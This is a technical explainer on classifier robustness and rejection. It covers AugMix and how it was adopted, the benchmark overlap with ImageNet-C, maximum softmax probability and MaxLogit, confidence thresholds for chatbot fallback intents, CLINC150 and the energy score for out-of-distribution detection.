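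One pixel in the sign's white lettering might have a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. The three chains change it to 180, 120 and 60. The 60 comes from a rotation that moved the darker background onto that spot. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 90 + 36 + 12 = 138. If m is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 138, or about 175.

AugMix averages several short chains of operations because a single long chain soon makes a picture unrecognisable. The short chains give as much variety, and blending in the original keeps the result close to a real photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues left out contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, which overlap with ImageNet-C, and added no noise or blur. They also warned that a poorly chosen operation can change an image's correct label. Swapping a bird's colours, for example, may turn it into another species.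 Road signs carry the same risk because their colours have meaning.

### The penalty for inconsistent answers

At each training step the network classifies three versions of the image: the original and two independent mixtures. Call the resulting sets of probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, and their average M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the three disagree:

JS = [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3,

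where KL(p‖M), the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Mᵢ) over the classes, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from the average. The training loss is

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ·JS.

L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, y is the correct label, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "stop" a probability of 90% on the original and 60% on each mixture. The average is 70%, the three KL terms are about 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023, and JS is their mean, 0.054. JS would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The mixtures affect training only through JS, because L uses only the prediction on the original.

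Unlike a plain KL term, JS also has an upper limit, which is the logarithm of the number of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that two mixtures worked better than one, and that a third added little.

### Results on corrupted and clean images

The first tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which add the ImageNet-C corruptions to those photographs. Averaged over four network designs, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with AugMix. AutoAugment, without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, lowered it only to 26.0%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error rate was 55.6% with standard training, 38.3% with AugMix and 52.5% with AutoAugment.

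When the researchers added AugMix's ingredients separately, most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from the variety of the altered images. One network's error was 26.9% with standard training. A single random chain of alterations per image cut it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss brought it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%.

The ImageNet comparison included Stylized ImageNet, the earlier method of training on repainted photographs. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. The flip rate is the ImageNet-P score, and lower is better.

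| Training method | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| AutoAugment, overlap removed | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix + Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix improved accuracy on corrupted images without the loss of clean accuracy that came with Stylized ImageNet. The standard network's mCE is higher in this table than the 76.7% in the original benchmark paper, so the scores are best compared within the table. The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 passes through the data, and this long training may account for some of their clean accuracy. The researchers later released AugMix weights on GitHub with an mCE of 65.3%, about three points better than in the paper.

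AugMix also improved calibration. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.0% to 8.5%, compared with 17.4% for AutoAugment. On ImageNet-C, its calibration error stayed nearly level as the corruptions grew more severe, even though the network made more mistakes.

Much of AugMix's benefit seems to depend on the consistency loss. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports results for AugMix trained without it. The mCE fell by only 7 points, from 78.2% to 71.0%. The flip rate fell by about 5 points, from 58.0% to 52.7%, whereas the full method had cut it by 20. Calibration error on ImageNet-C was 9.2%, better than the 12.0% of standard training but worse than AutoAugment's 8.0% and Stylized ImageNet's 6.5%. This experiment fine-tuned an existing network for 90 passes, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. The result matters for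 adoption because several libraries offer only the mixing, without the loss.

### Training that resembles the test

Leaving the test corruptions out of training does not guarantee a fair test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, pointed out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. Inverting bright pixels resembles impulse noise. AugMix does both, so it may in effect train a network on some of the test corruptions.

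The three researchers, then at Facebook AI Research, measured the resemblance. They represented each operation or corruption by f, the average change it makes to the internal features of a trained network. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where a ranges over a large sample of the alterations that the method produces. They used the nearest sample instead of the average because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a blend of impulse noise and motion blur, error on the noise stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from the blend.

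They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks made fewer mistakes when their altered training images were more like the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. This suggested that a method could do well on ImageNet-C and poorly on other corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like the originals, with strengths set so that a standard network had the same error rate on both sets. The table gives average error rates on ImageNet-C and on this new set, ImageNet-C-bar. DeepAugment is a later method by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues.

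| Training method | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Compared with standard training, AugMix cut error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C but only 5.3 points on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. The gain also varied widely by corruption. Error fell from 68.6% to 43.2% on one kind of noise, but only from 76.7% to 76.4% on "inverse sparkles". The ImageNet-C score therefore overstates AugMix's benefit. Mintun and colleagues gave the example of a driving system that passes the common corruption tests and then fails on glare. A carmaker could reduce that risk by holding some dissimilar corruptions out of training and tuning and using them for a final test.

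### An option in most libraries, a default in one

RandAugment and TrivialAugment are simpler alternatives to AugMix. RandAugment applies a few random operations from AutoAugment's list, all at the same strength, which the developer tunes. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength and needs no tuning. Unlike AugMix, neither mixes several versions of an image or adds a loss term.

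| Software | Status of AugMix | Method in its default or main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| timm | Option | RandAugment in most examples |
| torchvision | Option | TrivialAugment |
| MosaicML Composer | Option | None |
| Keras 3 | Option | None |
| Ultralytics | Option for classification | RandAugment |
| OpenVINO Training Extensions 1.6.1 | Default for classification | AugMix |

The first of these to adopt AugMix was timm, a popular collection of vision models and training scripts. According to the changelog on PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, timm added AugMix and the consistency loss in January 2020, the month after the paper appeared. At the end of that month it replaced its ResNet-50 weights with ones from further AugMix experiments, so anyone who then downloaded the standard ResNet-50 got one trained with the consistency loss.

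The recipe for those weights, in Hugging Face's *Scripts*, keeps AugMix's three-way loss but makes the two altered copies with RandAugment instead of AugMix's mixing. The network reached 79.04% accuracy on clean images, against 78.99% for an earlier AugMix run. The developer of timm considered the difference statistically insignificant. The new network was more robust than the earlier one on ImageNetV2 and on a set of sketches, though the developer had changed other settings as well.

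Other libraries adopted AugMix's image mixing without its consistency loss. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, added AugMix in version 0.13 in 2022 and still documents it in version 0.29 in 2026. PyTorch's *AugMix* describes an image transform, so users who want the consistency loss have to write it themselves. By default, the transform includes the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations that Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately removed. An earlier Keras version, described in Keras' *AugMix*, left out brightness, contrast and sharpness, but the current version, described in Keras' *AugMix layer*, includes them by default. The current version also applies the same random chains to every image in a batch, which reduces the variety that produced most of the improvement in the original experiments.

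Ultralytics, which makes a widely used family of YOLO vision models, offers AugMix only for classification. Its object detectors use a separate set of augmentations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, includes AugMix in its Responsible AI Toolbox.

The exception is OpenVINO Training Extensions, Intel's toolkit for training vision models on a customer's own images. According to OpenVINO's *Fast Data Loading*, the toolkit runs a fast version of AugMix by default, so some companies have probably trained classifiers with AugMix without choosing it or even knowing about it.

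That is the closest documented example to use in a product. There is no public record of a commercial product or a major company's vision model whose developers trained it with AugMix. The PixMix paper cites Tesla's 2021 AI Day as evidence that augmentation is used in practice, but the citation concerns augmented and simulated data in general, not AugMix specifically.

### Why simpler methods won

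The most detailed account of AugMix's drawbacks comes from MosaicML, a company that supported the method and made the Composer training library. It tagged an early version of its *AugMix* "Increased Accuracy" and "Increased CPU Usage". MosaicML found that the recommended settings made training between 1.1 and 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model. The CPU prepares the images while the graphics chip trains the network, and if the CPU falls behind, the expensive graphics chip sits idle. Each mixture uses three chains of up to three operations, or up to nine operations in total. The consistency loss needs two mixtures, which raises the maximum to 18.

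To reduce this overhead, Intel rewrote AugMix in Cython, which compiles Python-like code to run faster. The overhead also matters less for large models, which keep the graphics chip busy for longer on each image. The computation added by the consistency loss is harder to reduce, because the network has to process three images for every one in the training set. MosaicML left the loss out of Composer for that reason. The PixMix paper also left it out of its comparison, noting that it needs at least three times the memory.

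MosaicML measured a gain of about half a percentage point in clean accuracy on ImageNet from AugMix without the loss, compared with 1.5 points for the full method in the original paper. The small gain does not by itself explain why developers preferred other methods, because TrivialAugment's was no larger. In PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), adding TrivialAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.3 points. AutoAugment and RandAugment did no better, so the team kept TrivialAugment, which has nothing to tune. The two gains come from different recipes, but they suggest that developers chose TrivialAugment because it was simpler and needed less computation.

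PyTorch's team also selected methods by accuracy on clean images, which does not measure AugMix's main strength. Longer training, eventually 600 passes through the data, added 1.8 points in the same recipe, although the team warned that this figure overstated the effect of training length alone. A developer who had three times the computing power and wanted higher clean accuracy would probably use it for more passes rather than for the consistency loss.

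Pretraining on very large collections of images is another possible explanation. Mintun and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs. It misclassified 38.1% of ImageNet-C images and 39.2% of ImageNet-C-bar images, so its accuracy hardly dropped between the two sets, and it did better than any of the augmented ResNet-50s. The network was also much bigger, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the data. According to Hugging Face's *Training parameters for augreg2*, the developers of one of timm's pretrained vision transformers turned off the consistency loss.

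PyTorch chose TrivialAugment for networks that it trained from scratch on ImageNet alone, the setting where AugMix had its best results, so pretraining cannot be the full explanation. The computation AugMix requires and PyTorch's selection of methods by accuracy on unaltered images explain that choice better. Pretraining has probably mattered more since then, because fewer companies now train vision models from scratch.

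MosaicML also warns in its card that CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are no longer out-of-distribution for a network trained with the full set of operations, which it recommends, because the network has already seen some of the same alterations. The same applies to the defaults in torchvision and Keras 3. As with web-scale training data, the overlap is mostly harmless to a carmaker, provided it doesn't present the score as evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The card was still in MosaicML's documentation in March 2026.

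### DeepAugment and PixMix

DeepAugment makes stranger images than AugMix does. It passes a photograph through a neural network that normally turns one image into another, while randomly distorting that network's internals. The object usually remains recognisable, but its textures and colours change. In the figures from Mintun and colleagues, DeepAugment did better than AugMix on both sets of corruptions, and combining the two methods did best.

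*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a reason why AugMix and DeepAugment work well together. AugMix produces many images close to the original, while DeepAugment and style transfer produce images almost entirely further away. Combining AugMix with either method should therefore help more than combining DeepAugment with style transfer, and both combinations with AugMix notably improved robustness.

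PixMix, from 2021, mixes training photographs with pictures unrelated to the classes. Hendrycks, Andy Zou and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. PixMix adds or multiplies these into a photograph over at most four rounds and keeps the photograph's label. It avoids AugMix's two main drawbacks because it needs only about two operations per image on average and no extra loss.

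PixMix also aimed to improve more than robustness to corruption, since methods that help on corrupted images sometimes harm the detection of unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, AugMix without its loss lowered AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a normal one, from 91.9% to 89.2%, while PixMix raised it to 97.0%. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues reported an mCE of 65.8% for PixMix and 71.0% for AugMix without the loss. PixMix also had slightly better clean accuracy and lower calibration error, but Stylized ImageNet did better than PixMix on paintings and other renditions.

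PixMix also did much better than AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar, with an error rate of 44.3% against 56.5%. This seems to answer Mintun and colleagues, but perhaps only partly. Several of the corruptions in that set lay generated patterns, such as concentric waves, over the photograph, and training on images mixed with fractals may prepare a model for those corruptions in particular.

Despite these advantages, Ultralytics lists neither DeepAugment nor PixMix among its options, and there is no public record of a product trained with either. DeepAugment needs an extra network and PixMix needs an extra collection of pictures, whereas RandAugment and TrivialAugment need only a few lines of code.

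### Small and specialised models

Researchers are still extending AugMix. In 2026, Yang and colleagues described augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and listed later methods that extend AugMix's mixing to artistic style, spatial distortion and image frequencies. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and mixing inside the network. It ranked first for corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images on the public leaderboard RobustBench, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). These tests use small images and mostly small networks, a very different setting from that of models trained on web data.

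The evidence for using AugMix on small models is mixed. MosaicML cautioned that it makes training harder and may lower quality for small models and short runs. The original results give this some support. The simplest of the four networks tested had its error on clean CIFAR-10 images rise from 6.1% to 6.5%, but its error on corrupted images fell from 30.8% to 15.0%. A factory with poor lighting might accept the small rise in clean error, but a team that looks only at clean accuracy would not.

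AugMix's benefit is less certain when companies adapt a pretrained model to their own images, as many now do. *InstructMixup* (2026) still includes AugMix as a comparison method when fine-tuning two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, to tell bird species apart. This shows continued interest in AugMix, but a test on ordinary bird photographs provides little evidence of whether it helps with fog or a dirty lens.

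*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which replaces one of the two mixtures in the consistency loss with an adversarial example, an image altered specifically to fool the network. In earlier work on X-rays, this made classifiers more robust to both noise and attacks. It also raised accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training usually lowers, but the classifiers were somewhat less resistant to attacks than adversarial training can make them.

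## Maximum softmax probability: rejecting inputs on low confidence

Training on altered images, as AugMix does, reduces a classifier's mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. A system can limit the harm by rejecting inputs that its classifier is likely to get wrong. The simplest way to find these inputs is to check the probability that the classifier gives its top answer, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech in 2016, and later researchers used it as a baseline for new detectors. Many chatbots follow a similar rule of rejecting inputs when confidence is low, though the idea is much older than Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper.

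### The score and the threshold

If a classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ(x) for an input x, then

MSP(x) = max over i of pᵢ(x).

The system accepts the classifier's answer if MSP(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise rejects the input. With a threshold of 80%, the carmaker's system would accept a clear sign that the classifier gives a 93% probability of being a stop sign. It would reject a muddy sign that the classifier gives 55% for "stop" and 40% for "yield", and the car could slow down. The method needs no retraining or extra data, because the classifier already computes these probabilities.

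Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to detect both wrong answers on ordinary inputs and out-of-distribution inputs. They didn't recommend a threshold, because the best one depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless rejection. Instead, they measured how well MSP ranks inputs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of normal inputs accepted against the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random normal input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one.

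Suppose four real signs get MSPs of 99%, 95%, 90% and 60%, and three advertisements get 93%, 70% and 50%. The sign has the higher MSP in nine of the 12 possible pairs of a sign and an advertisement, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all seven scores were between 99% and 100%, in the same order, the AUROC would still be 75%, even though the classifier would be labelling advertisements with near certainty.

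AUROC also ignores how rare the strange inputs are, which can make a detector look better than it is. For a handwritten-digit classifier, MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. But fewer than 2% of the answers were wrong, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for rarity, was only 48%. Roughly speaking, half of the digits that the detector flagged were false alarms.

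### Results on images, text and speech

MSP distinguished wrong answers from right ones much better than chance in every test. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100, 82% for a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative, and between 89% and 91% for three classifiers that sorted texts by topic. The probabilities themselves were misleading, because the CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top answer an average probability of 80% on the images it got wrong, and the digit classifier gave 86%.

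The results for unfamiliar inputs varied more. The last column gives the average MSP on the unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC (%) | Average MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85 | 92 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
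| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75 | 65 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61 | 93 |
| Clear speech | Speech with street noise | 100 | 52 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

The weakest result, 61%, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blog posts. Blog posts are closer to newspaper prose than tweets are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked them as unusually close to the training data. Inputs that differ from the training data but closely resemble it are called near-OOD inputs.

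MSP also depends on whether an unusual input makes the network less confident. In the speech test in the table, background noise more than doubled the network's transcription errors, and MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly. Hendrycks and Gimpel then tested a network with a different design. Noise raised its error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC for detecting noisy speech ranged from 68% to 94%. A company may not mind if a detector misses inputs that its model handles correctly. The pizza advertisement is a worse case, because the network gets it wrong and may still be confident.

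Hendrycks and Gimpel called MSP a baseline, meaning a simple method that new ones should beat, and they also presented a method that beat it. This method adds a component that reconstructs the input from the network's internal features and scores how normal the input is. On the second speech network, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. Unlike MSP, it had to learn from artificially distorted examples.

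### MaxLogit, for classifiers with many classes

MSP runs into trouble when many classes look alike. A classifier with 1,000 classes may split its probability between two similar breeds of dog, giving 48% to each. The MSP is then low although the dog is perfectly familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead:

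MaxLogit(x) = max over i of zᵢ.

One high logit does not lower another, so the dog keeps a high score. MaxLogit also separates the stop sign from the pizza advertisement in the first section. Both had an MSP of 93%, but their largest logits were 5 and 1, respectively. The energy score, covered in the next section, uses the same information.

On CIFAR-10 the change made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%. On Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. It also cut FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones, from 53.0% to 36.6%.

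Those averages probably overstate how well MaxLogit works in practice. Much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. For photographs of scenes from 69 categories outside the training set, it rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 was about 89% with either method. With ImageNet as the training set, MaxLogit did better on photographs of textures (87% against 80%) but worse on one kind of random noise (79% against 89%).

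MaxLogit also became a baseline, including for researchers in the car industry. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues at Panasonic Automotive Systems called it the simplest and most powerful method. They reduced FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% by combining the largest logit with several others. There is no public record of either method being used in a Panasonic product.

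### Fallback intents in chatbots

Chatbots that handle a fixed set of tasks are the clearest example of confidence thresholds in products. Such a chatbot matches each message to an "intent" from a list, such as checking a balance or paying a bill. Customers often ask for something that isn't on the list, and a wrong guess could start the wrong transaction.

The main toolkits for building these chatbots all offer a confidence threshold. Google's Dialogflow selects the highest-scoring intent if its confidence reaches the threshold and a fallback intent otherwise, as Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains. AWS introduced the same rule for Amazon Lex in August 2020, and *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores* describes it. Rasa's open-source toolkit has a component that predicts an intent named "nlu_fallback" when every other score is too low, as described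 in Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*. Microsoft's conversational language understanding service has a compulsory "None" intent, which replaces the top intent when its score falls below the threshold, according to Microsoft's *None intent*. Cognigy, which makes software for customer-service agents, has two thresholds and asks the customer to confirm when the score lies between them.

| Product | Threshold in the documentation | Below the threshold |
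|---|---|---|
| Rasa | 0.7 (example, not a stated default) | Fallback intent |
| Amazon Lex | 0.4 (default) | Fallback intent |
| Dialogflow CX | 0.3 (default) | "No-match" event |
| Microsoft orchestration workflow | 0.5 (default) | None intent |
| Cognigy | 0.4 (default) | Confirmation down to 0.2, then rejection |

The Dialogflow figure comes from Google Cloud's reference for Dialogflow CX, one of the product's two versions. The Microsoft figure comes from *The "None" intent in orchestration workflow*, which covers a tool for routing messages between several chatbots.

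These thresholds can't be compared because the scores don't mean the same thing. An old Rasa manual, *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, warned that the score is "not a true probability that the prediction is correct". One of Rasa's classifiers usually gave very low scores, and another usually gave very high ones. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence* describes the score in an older version of Lex as relative, not absolute, and says it may change as Amazon improves the service. An update could therefore change which messages a bank's chatbot rejects, even if the bank keeps the same threshold. The documentation doesn't say whether any of these scores is a plain softmax probability, so they may only be related to MSP.

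Customers have to find a good threshold themselves. Rasa suggested comparing the scores of right and wrong answers on a test set, the same comparison Hendrycks and Gimpel made. Someone replying in a Rasa forum thread, *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, told a user whose correct intents scored around 0.6 that how to choose a threshold was "still an open research question". Microsoft advises customers to set the threshold from their own observations, but its built-in evaluation does not apply the threshold, so they can't use it to measure how well rejection works.

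Sometimes no threshold works, because the model is fully confident about irrelevant inputs. Microsoft's *Best practices for conversational language understanding* describes a chatbot with intents for sports, weather and alarms that assigned "Who built the Eiffel Tower?" to sports with a confidence of 1.00. Two other irrelevant messages also scored 1.00, which Microsoft says makes the threshold unusable. One of its remedies rescales the scores into a narrower range, somewhat as temperature scaling does, but this works less well for chatbots with few intents. Another is a training configuration that reserves some probability for messages outside the chatbot's domain. Microsoft tells customers who use it to set the threshold to 0, so a learned "none" class replaces the threshold.

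### From rejection to a person

A rejected message still needs a response. Lex returns up to five intents with their scores, and AWS's sample code asks a clarifying question if the top ones are close, such as 0.75 and 0.72. scikit-fallback, a Python library, offers the same idea for classifiers in general. It rejects an input if

p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < α,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and α is the smallest acceptable gap.

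Rasa's two-stage fallback first asks the user to confirm its best guess. If the user says no, it asks them to rephrase the message, and if that also fails, the chatbot can pass the conversation and its transcript to a human agent. Microsoft recommends asking no more than two such questions before directing the user elsewhere. The people who take over handle the cases the model was uncertain about, much like the doctors in Hendrycks and Gimpel's example of a diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for review.

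Rejected messages also show developers what customers want that the chatbot doesn't offer. Rasa advises developers to collect known out-of-scope requests, mostly from real conversations, and add them to the training data as a separate intent. The chatbot then has both a confidence threshold and a trained class for detecting such requests.

### CLINC150: a test built by a chatbot company

Researchers at Clinc, a conversational AI company in Michigan, measured how well the two approaches work. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes their dataset, now known as CLINC150, of 23,700 short requests from crowd workers. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. The other 1,200 are out of scope but similar in style, for example "how are my sports teams doing". Out-of-scope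 requests were hard to collect, since only about 69% of the replies qualified when the researchers asked for them.

Larson and colleagues criticised Hendrycks and Gimpel's use of whole datasets or held-out classes as unfamiliar inputs. These form a few coherent groups that differ a lot from the training data, whereas a chatbot's users make many kinds of requests that sound like things the chatbot might support. CLINC150 is largely a near-OOD test.

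The table compares a confidence threshold with an extra out-of-scope class trained on 100 or 250 examples. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests the system caught. BERT is a pretrained language model that the researchers adapted to the task, and MLP is a small neural network that takes ready-made sentence representations as input.

| Classifier | In-scope accuracy with threshold (%) | Recall with threshold (%) | Recall, 100 examples (%) | Recall, 250 examples (%) |
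|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.2 | 52.3 | 40.3 | 59.2 |
| MLP | 93.4 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Rasa | 90.9 | 31.2 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
| Dialogflow | 90.8 | 26.7 | 14.0 | 28.5 |

Even the best system missed a third of the out-of-scope requests, and Dialogflow with a threshold missed nearly three-quarters. Halving the training data for each intent cut Rasa's recall with a threshold from 31.2% to 1.0%. A third approach, a separate classifier that screened each request first, caught at most 52.8% of out-of-scope requests.

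The threshold results depend partly on how the researchers set the threshold. They chose the value that scored best overall on validation data with 3,000 in-scope requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, which probably favoured accepting too many requests. A bank worried about wrong transfers could set a stricter threshold, which would catch more out-of-scope requests but also cause more needless fallbacks. The figures also describe the products as they were in 2019.

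The dataset is still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) used it to test a new detector. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) used it to test systems that group texts using language models. It kept the out-of-scope requests as a "none" class, although two earlier studies of such systems had discarded them.

### Who deserves the credit

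Rejection on low confidence goes back to C. K. Chow, who wrote about character recognition in 1957 and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a rejection costs t. If the top class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The best policy is to reject when 1 − p is greater than t, or in other words when

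p < 1 − t.

If an unnecessary question to a customer is a tenth as bad as a wrong transfer, the chatbot should reject every answer with confidence below 90%. This is the MSP rule with the threshold calculated from how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct and the input belongs to one of the known classes. Neither condition holds when a neural network labels noise as a digit with 91% probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that ranking inputs by their maximum softmax probability is still useful when these conditions fail, and they gave researchers common tasks and measures for comparing detectors. They cited 1997 work on confidence in speech recognition but did not cite Chow.

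Rasa, AWS, Google and Microsoft document confidence thresholds in their guides to fallback settings, but the guides cite no research papers, so there is no evidence that these companies took their thresholds from Hendrycks and Gimpel. The paper's influence is easier to see in how people test thresholds. Clinc's researchers cited it as similar earlier work, though they criticised its choice of inputs. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) cited it as a reason to use CLINC150's out-of-scope requests only for testing.

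### Thresholds in assistants built on language models

A large language model can choose a message's intent from a list without task-specific training. Several toolkits now combine one with the older classifier, and some of them now use the threshold to determine when to call the language model.

Amazon Lex has an option to use a language model to help interpret users' messages. AWS's *Amazon Lex improves conversational accuracy with LLM-Assisted NLU* announced it in June 2025. According to AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU*, the option has two modes. In Fallback mode, the ordinary classifier processes each message first, and Lex calls the language model if the classifier's score is below the threshold or the message would otherwise go to the fallback intent. In Primary mode, the language model processes every message, and AWS's description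 mentions no threshold. The feature is off by default, according to AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification*.

In May 2026 AWS wrote that hundreds of customers were using the feature and that customers had reported 23.5% fewer fallback responses, according to HKU SPACE's repost of its article, *Improve bot accuracy with Amazon Lex Assisted NLU*. Some of that drop presumably came from recognizing valid requests that the old classifier had missed, but a system can also reduce fallbacks by accepting requests it should reject. CLINC150's measure, the share of out-of-scope requests caught, would be more informative.

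Dialogflow CX also keeps its threshold, but when no intent matches, a language model can write the reply in place of a fixed apology, as Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* describes. If the model produces a banned phrase or an unsafe reply, the chatbot gives the fixed response instead. Voiceflow's *Intent Classification using LLMs (Hybrid)* describes a system that uses the older classifier's scores to shortlist at most ten intents, from which a language model chooses. If something goes wrong, the system uses the classifier's own answer.

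Microsoft has moved furthest from the older design. In *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Azure AI Language Conversational Language Understanding* (2025), it offers customers a choice between a language model that needs only a description of each intent and a classifier they train themselves. It lists confidence scores as one of the trained classifier's extra features. Microsoft will retire the whole service on March 31, 2029, and recommends building new projects on general models from its Foundry platform.

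## The energy score and later out-of-distribution detectors

A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses any unfamiliar input that makes the classifier confident. Softmax contributes to this because it discards the overall level of the logits, which is often lower for unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, which keeps that level and, like MSP, works on a trained classifier without retraining. Researchers have since published many rival detectors, and some now argue that the usual ways of building them can't work reliably.

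### What softmax discards

The score borrows a formula from physics, the Gibbs distribution, in which states with low energy are more probable than states with high energy. For a classifier it is

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−E(x, j)/T),

where x is the input, y is a class, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Softmax has exactly this form if the energy of each class is minus its logit. The denominator is then the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all the classes. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by −T gives a single energy for the whole input:

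E(x; T) = −T ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T).

High logits give low energy, so familiar inputs should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. Liu and colleagues use −E as the score and reject an input if −E is at or below a threshold. Raising T made the detector worse, so they set it to 1, which leaves only the threshold to tune.

The stop sign in the first section had logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials add up to 159.5, so its negative energy is ln 159.5, or 5.07. The pizza advertisement's logits were each four points lower, so its negative energy is 1.07, although both images had an MSP of 93%. Adding a constant to every logit lowers the energy by that constant but doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

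At T = 1 the two scores are related by

ln MSP(x) = E(x) + max zᵢ.

For the stop sign this is −5.07 + 5 = −0.07, and exp(−0.07) is 93%. A familiar input tends to have a low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99, but the two photographs' negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

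The energy score is close to MaxLogit, which uses only the largest logit. With K classes, −E exceeds the largest logit by at most ln K, and the difference is close to zero when one logit is much larger than the rest.

Liu and colleagues also argued that energy reflects how probable an input is, because training pushes down the energy of the correct class. This argument seems weaker than their experiments. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so raising every logit by 10 lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore can't by itself force familiar images to have low energy, though networks often do give them larger logits.

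### FPR95 and the first results

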